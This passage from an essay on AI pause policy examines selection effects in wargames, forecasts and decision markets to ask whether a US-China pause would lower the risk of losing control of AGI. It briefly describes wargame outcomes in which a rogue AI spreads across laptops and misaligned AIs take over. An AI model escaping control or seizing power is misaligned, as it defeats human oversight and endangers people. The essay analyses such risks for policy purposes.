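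In about ten other games, the organisers announced at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A. The players still had to work out the details. Kokotajlo says these games went much better on average.

This is a little like a medical trial, because the organisers decided which games would begin with a deal. Those deals therefore didn't depend on the players being unusually frightened or skilled at diplomacy. In the ordinary games, players chose for themselves. In about four of them, a rogue AI was already loose, moving from one group of laptops to another, so the players agreed to shut down AI development and rebuild it slowly. At least one superpower was also running a secret AI project with smuggled chips.

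Those games ran out of time before anyone knew how they would end. If the rogue AI had gone on to win most of them, someone comparing them with the other ordinary games might have blamed the shutdown, even though the rogue AI had caused both the shutdown and much of the danger. The games that started with a deal avoid this problem because the organisers announced the deal without waiting for a disaster.

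Misaligned AIs still took over in roughly two of those games. The players limited computing power but did not make AI research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, alignment research made little progress, and a new administration then lifted the limits and rushed to superintelligence. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader, which would not count as losing control of AI.

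Two takeovers in ten games would be a rate of 20%, not far from Kokotajlo's 15%. But with only ten games, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 56%, even if the games were a random sample of real futures. They aren't a random sample, and the people who ran them also wrote the plan. Players also learn from an announced deal that both governments are willing to cooperate, which may change how the players behave even if they never slow AI down.

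The organisers could separate these effects by starting every game with the same informal agreement and tossing a coin to decide whether it collapses on the first turn for a reason unrelated to AI. Every game would then begin with equally willing governments, but only some games would have a slowdown.

### Asking about the deal that nearly happened

Forecasters could do the same thing in their heads. Someone would need to ask them for three probabilities:

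1. The United States and China agree in 2030 to halt frontier AI development for at least five years, and AGI arrives later. How likely are people to lose control of it?
2. The two governments are about to sign the same agreement, but it collapses because a leader dies suddenly. They don't pause, and AGI arrives. How likely are people to lose control of it?
3. The two governments never come close to an agreement, and AGI arrives. How likely are people to lose control of it?

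The answer to question 1 minus the answer to question 2 is the effect of the pause in worlds that would agree to one. The answer to question 2 minus the answer to question 3 is the selection effect, provided that near-agreements are rare enough to ignore among the worlds that don't pause. Here are two invented sets of answers:

| | Dana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk after a pause | 15% | 15% |
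| 2. Risk if the deal collapses by chance | 55% | 75% |
| 3. Risk if there is never nearly a deal | 70% | 70% |
| Effect of the pause | −40 points | −60 points |
| Selection effect | −15 points | +5 points |

Dana thinks governments that could make such an agreement would also be fairly careful without it. Luis expects them to agree mainly if alignment looks very hard. They would give the same answers to an ordinary survey with only questions 1 and 3, even though Luis's estimate of how much the pause reduces the risk is 1.5 times Dana's.

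Forecasters should also say how likely AGI is to arrive in each case. A world that stays paused forever would not count in question 1, but if its deal had collapsed, it would probably have built AGI and counted in question 2. The two answers would then describe somewhat different groups of worlds, so the pause alone would not explain the difference between them.

Nobody could score all three answers, because at most one of these situations will happen. Forecasting platforms could still ask about the causes of selection, since those questions can be settled before AGI arrives. For example, they could ask how likely a serious AI incident is in the year before the United States and China sign a long pause, if they ever do, and how likely one is in a year that doesn't lead to an agreement. If forecasters gave 80% for the first and 20% for the second, they would be predicting that pauses tend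 to follow alarming events. They would still have to decide how much to infer from those events about the difficulty of alignment.

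## Is the lower risk of pausing worlds a reason to pause?

Dana and Luis, the two invented forecasters, both put the risk 55 percentage points lower in worlds that pause than in worlds that never come near a deal. But by Dana's estimates, a president who signed a deal would cut her own country's risk by 40 points, and by Luis's, she would cut it by 60. The effect differs from the gap because signing wouldn't change what kind of world she lives in, so a president who saw only the gap might misjudge the benefit of signing.

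The mistake is easiest to see when pausing has no effect on risk. In the version of the 1,000 invented worlds where only coordination affects whether governments pause, 34% of the pausing worlds lose control of AGI, compared with 45% of the rest. Weakly coordinated worlds have an average risk of 50%. If campaigners persuade the government of one such world to pause, that world joins the group with the lower average risk, but its own risk does not change.

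People who design betting markets have argued about this mistake for more than two decades. Besides their theory, the evidence consists of more invented figures and one test with play money.

### Betting on a decision

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what will happen if somebody makes a particular decision. He soon called their use in government *futarchy*, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. One of his early examples, in his slides *Conditional Markets*, compares the chance of war if the United States moves its troops with the chance if it doesn't.

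Traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if people still control AI in 2060, and get their money back if the main powers haven't agreed on a long pause by 2030. A second contract could pay $1 under the same condition, but refund traders if the powers *have* agreed on a pause by then. If the first contract sells for 80 cents and the second for 55, traders put the risk of losing control at 20% with a pause and 45% without one. A government might take this as a reason to pause.

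*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect, but that voters demand when emissions have risen and the weather has become frightening. Emissions are then higher in worlds with the treaty, so accurate prediction market prices make it look harmful even though it has no effect. A pause that governments sign after an alarming AI incident could look harmful for the same reason.

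Forecasters think a pause is more likely if a model proves dangerous. Metaculus asked 28 people how likely developers were to pause training because a language model had a dangerous capability. They gave 3% if a model passed a test of autonomous replication before 2025, and 1% if none did. By those forecasts, news of a pause would triple the odds that a model had passed, though some link was likely because the question counted only pauses over dangerous capabilities. No model met the test condition, so Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast and nobody can score it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats this as a general limit of conditional forecasts, which we can check only for the condition that occurs.

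Misleading prices can favour bad policies as well as count against good ones. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical market that approves a useless half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, because people would build it only if the economy was thriving. The same market might reject a helpful bailout, because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming.

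Comparing the worlds that pause with the rest can give the wrong answer about whether a pause helps. In the invented worlds, a pause that slightly reduced every world's risk still looked harmful when only alignment difficulty led governments to adopt it, so accurate prices would count against it. If only coordination determines which worlds pause, and the pause makes every world a tenth more dangerous, the pausing worlds lose control 37% of the time and the rest 45%, so a harmful pause would look like a good idea.

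### Can better markets fix this?

Letting the market decide would remove politicians' motives from the decision, but Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that prices could still mislead. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. The organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

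Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other people discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and he will get his money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, he will win.

Somebody then ran this test on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money. Traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Under the rules, the organiser would reveal the truth about coin B a day before the markets closed, and Dynomight accepts that the closing prices were right.

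Hanson replies that the bias arises only if new information comes out after traders set a price and then affects the decision. He thinks organisers can usually prevent this. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests letting officials trade on what they know and announcing exactly when the decision will be made. If nobody knows the date in advance, the organisers can open a market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

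These remedies would be hard to apply to an AI treaty. Negotiations might continue for years after the first bets, and governments could decide whether to sign based on classified tests. Officials who traded on those tests would be leaking secrets. A commenter on Dynomight's post adds that the distortion mainly affects options that traders don't expect anyone to choose, and a long pause is probably one of them.

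Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. In one version, an official rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all the traders get refunds and she decides as she likes. If it lands on 20, the bets count and she decides by tossing a coin. The coin toss doesn't depend on how frightened or competent a government is, so the prices should reflect the effect of the decision itself.

This can work where there are many small decisions. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes bets on whether scientific findings will hold up when a study is repeated. Each study might have a 5% chance of being selected for repetition, and bets on the selected studies pay 20 times as much to make up for the studies that aren't selected. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that decision makers who randomise must sometimes choose an option that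 the forecasts say is worse. No government would do that with its only AI treaty. Even Hanson's milder suggestion, to reject a random 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, would throw away one in 20 successfully negotiated treaties.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives reasons to doubt that a little randomness would help anyway. If a coin decides 5% of cases and all bets count, the misleading link between the decision and underlying conditions shrinks by only 5%. If bets count only in the random cases, manipulation becomes cheap. In the essay's example, a coin decides 1% of cases and officials otherwise follow the market 80% of the time. A company bidding for a government contract could put about 160 times the contract's value into manipulating the price and still expect to profit. AI companies that opposed a pause might have the money and the motive to try something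 similar.

Conditional forecasts could also mislead regulators about when to end a pause. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes pausing frontier development when the forecast risk of disaster gets too high, and restarting once the risk forecast if development restarts has fallen for a fixed period. Suppose a new system has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and if not, 2%. Regulators plan to run tests that would catch a dangerous system four times out of five.

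Forecasters who expect a restart only after the system passes its tests will put the risk given a restart at about 6%. If regulators treat that figure as permission to restart without the tests, the real risk is 16%. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what each choice would cause are more relevant to decisions, but expects those forecasts to depend heavily on the details of the regulation.

### Pausing for the good news

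Some philosophers think an action can be worth taking because it is evidence of a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. Price (2011) describes the long dispute between this view and the view that only an action's effects matter. On the first view, perhaps a president should agree to a pause because pausing worlds tend to be safe, so her agreeing would be evidence that her world is safe.

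But the president already knows much of what an outsider would learn from her signature. She has met her ministers, and she knows whether she is signing out of fear. If she signs only to make her world look safe, her signature is not the same kind of evidence as those of presidents who signed for other reasons.

### The worlds that a push would add

Hanson has also suggested election bets that count only if the vote is very close, so that the result is almost random. A treaty needs two thirds of the US Senate, so if all 100 senators vote, it passes with 67 votes and fails with 66. Bets that counted only at those two totals would compare worlds with nearly the same support for a pause. Dynomight warns that a close result can have its own effects, and a treaty that barely passed might be easier for the next president to abandon. Campaigners need to take such effects into account, since a small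 effort can change the outcome only when the vote is close.

A *marginal* world is one that pauses only because of a small extra push. It may differ greatly from the average pausing world. In the original table of 1,000 worlds, where both traits affect pausing, if a campaign doubled the chance of a pause in weakly coordinated worlds and changed nothing else, another 21 worlds would pause, 14 of them with a hard alignment problem. The average risk in those 21 worlds would have been 60% without a pause.

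| | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 111 worlds that pause anyway, if the pause halves their risk | 41% | 20.5% | 20.5 points |
| The 21 marginal worlds, if the pause halves their risk | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| The 21 marginal worlds, if the pause removes a tenth of their risk | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

If the pause removes the same share of risk everywhere, the marginal worlds, which pause only if pushed, remain more dangerous than the other pausing worlds, but their risk falls by more. It falls by more than the average pausing world's as long as the pause removes over 34% of it. The pause might remove less than that, because governments that needed a push may inspect badly or restart too soon.

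Other marginal worlds could end up much safer but gain little from pausing. If the campaign instead won over governments in worlds with strong coordination and a tractable alignment problem, and the pause halved their risk from 10% to 5%, those worlds would gain 5 percentage points, which is less than the worlds that end up at 54% gain.

The campaign also changes the average risk among pausing worlds. If the pause halves the risk in the 21 extra worlds, about six fewer of them lose control, yet the risk across all pausing worlds rises from 20.5% to 22%. If the pause instead raises the risk in the extra worlds by a tenth, about one more of them loses control, but pausing worlds still have a much lower risk than the rest, 28% compared with 44%.

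### What advocates and critics need to show

Advocates of a pause often point to worlds that cooperate well, such as those in Greenblatt's Plan A, but a treaty that governments only narrowly agree to may not bring that much cooperation. Some advocates also argue that once governments are serious enough to pause, the other things that need to go right will tend to go right too. This is plausible for worlds that pause readily, but much less so for a world that campaigners had to push into pausing. Advocates therefore need to estimate the risk in such a world with and without a pause.

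Critics tend to point to reluctant worlds, where developers might hide projects or look for ways to build AGI with fewer chips. If such a world pauses and its risk is 54%, that is well above the 20.5% average but below the 60% it would have faced without a pause. To show that it shouldn't pause, critics have to argue either that pausing would push its risk above 60% or that a six-point reduction isn't worth the lost growth and delayed medicines, and either could be true.

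Campaigners also have to allow for the chance that their work changes nothing. In the example, a campaign that doubles the chance of a pause in weakly coordinated worlds raises it from 3% to 6%. If a pause halves a world's risk, the campaign lowers the average risk across all 700 of these worlds by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of them still don't pause.

### Campaigns that change the governments themselves

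So far, the campaign has changed only the decision to pause. But campaigners may also persuade governments to train inspectors and set up hotlines, or teach legislators how people could lose control of AI. That would change some of the traits that made pausing worlds safer.

Suppose a campaign makes 100 of the weakly coordinated worlds strongly coordinated, and the alignment problem is hard in half of them. The pause again halves the risk wherever governments adopt it.

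| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds that pause | 3 | 30 |
| Worlds that lose control, counting the effect of pauses | 49.1 | 24.5 |
| Worlds that would lose control if none could pause | 50 | 30 |

The campaign prevents about 25 catastrophes, and it would have prevented 20 of them even if pausing had been impossible. Someone comparing pausing worlds with others would count the benefit of better coordination as selection, because the pause didn't cause it, but for the campaigners it is an effect of their work. Even in the 70 worlds that still don't pause, the risk falls from 46% to 27%.

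Someone who cared only about those 20 catastrophes could try to build the institutions without asking for a pause. That might be easier, because governments would give up less, or harder, because they may see no need for inspectors without a pause agreement to verify. Greenblatt also advises changing a trait, by raising political will, in worlds where almost nobody is working on the danger.

The example assumes that better coordination makes AGI safer. If the two are correlated only because both result from a long period of peace, a new hotline may do little to reduce the risk. Campaigners can probably change how worried people are faster than they can build institutions, but the worry won't help much unless it is about the right danger. They have less influence over how hard alignment is, though they could press developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

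A campaign for a pause can also make a world worse at coordinating. If one party pushes a pause through as its own cause, the opposing party may come to reject inspections it would once have accepted, and that party may be in power when AGI is built.
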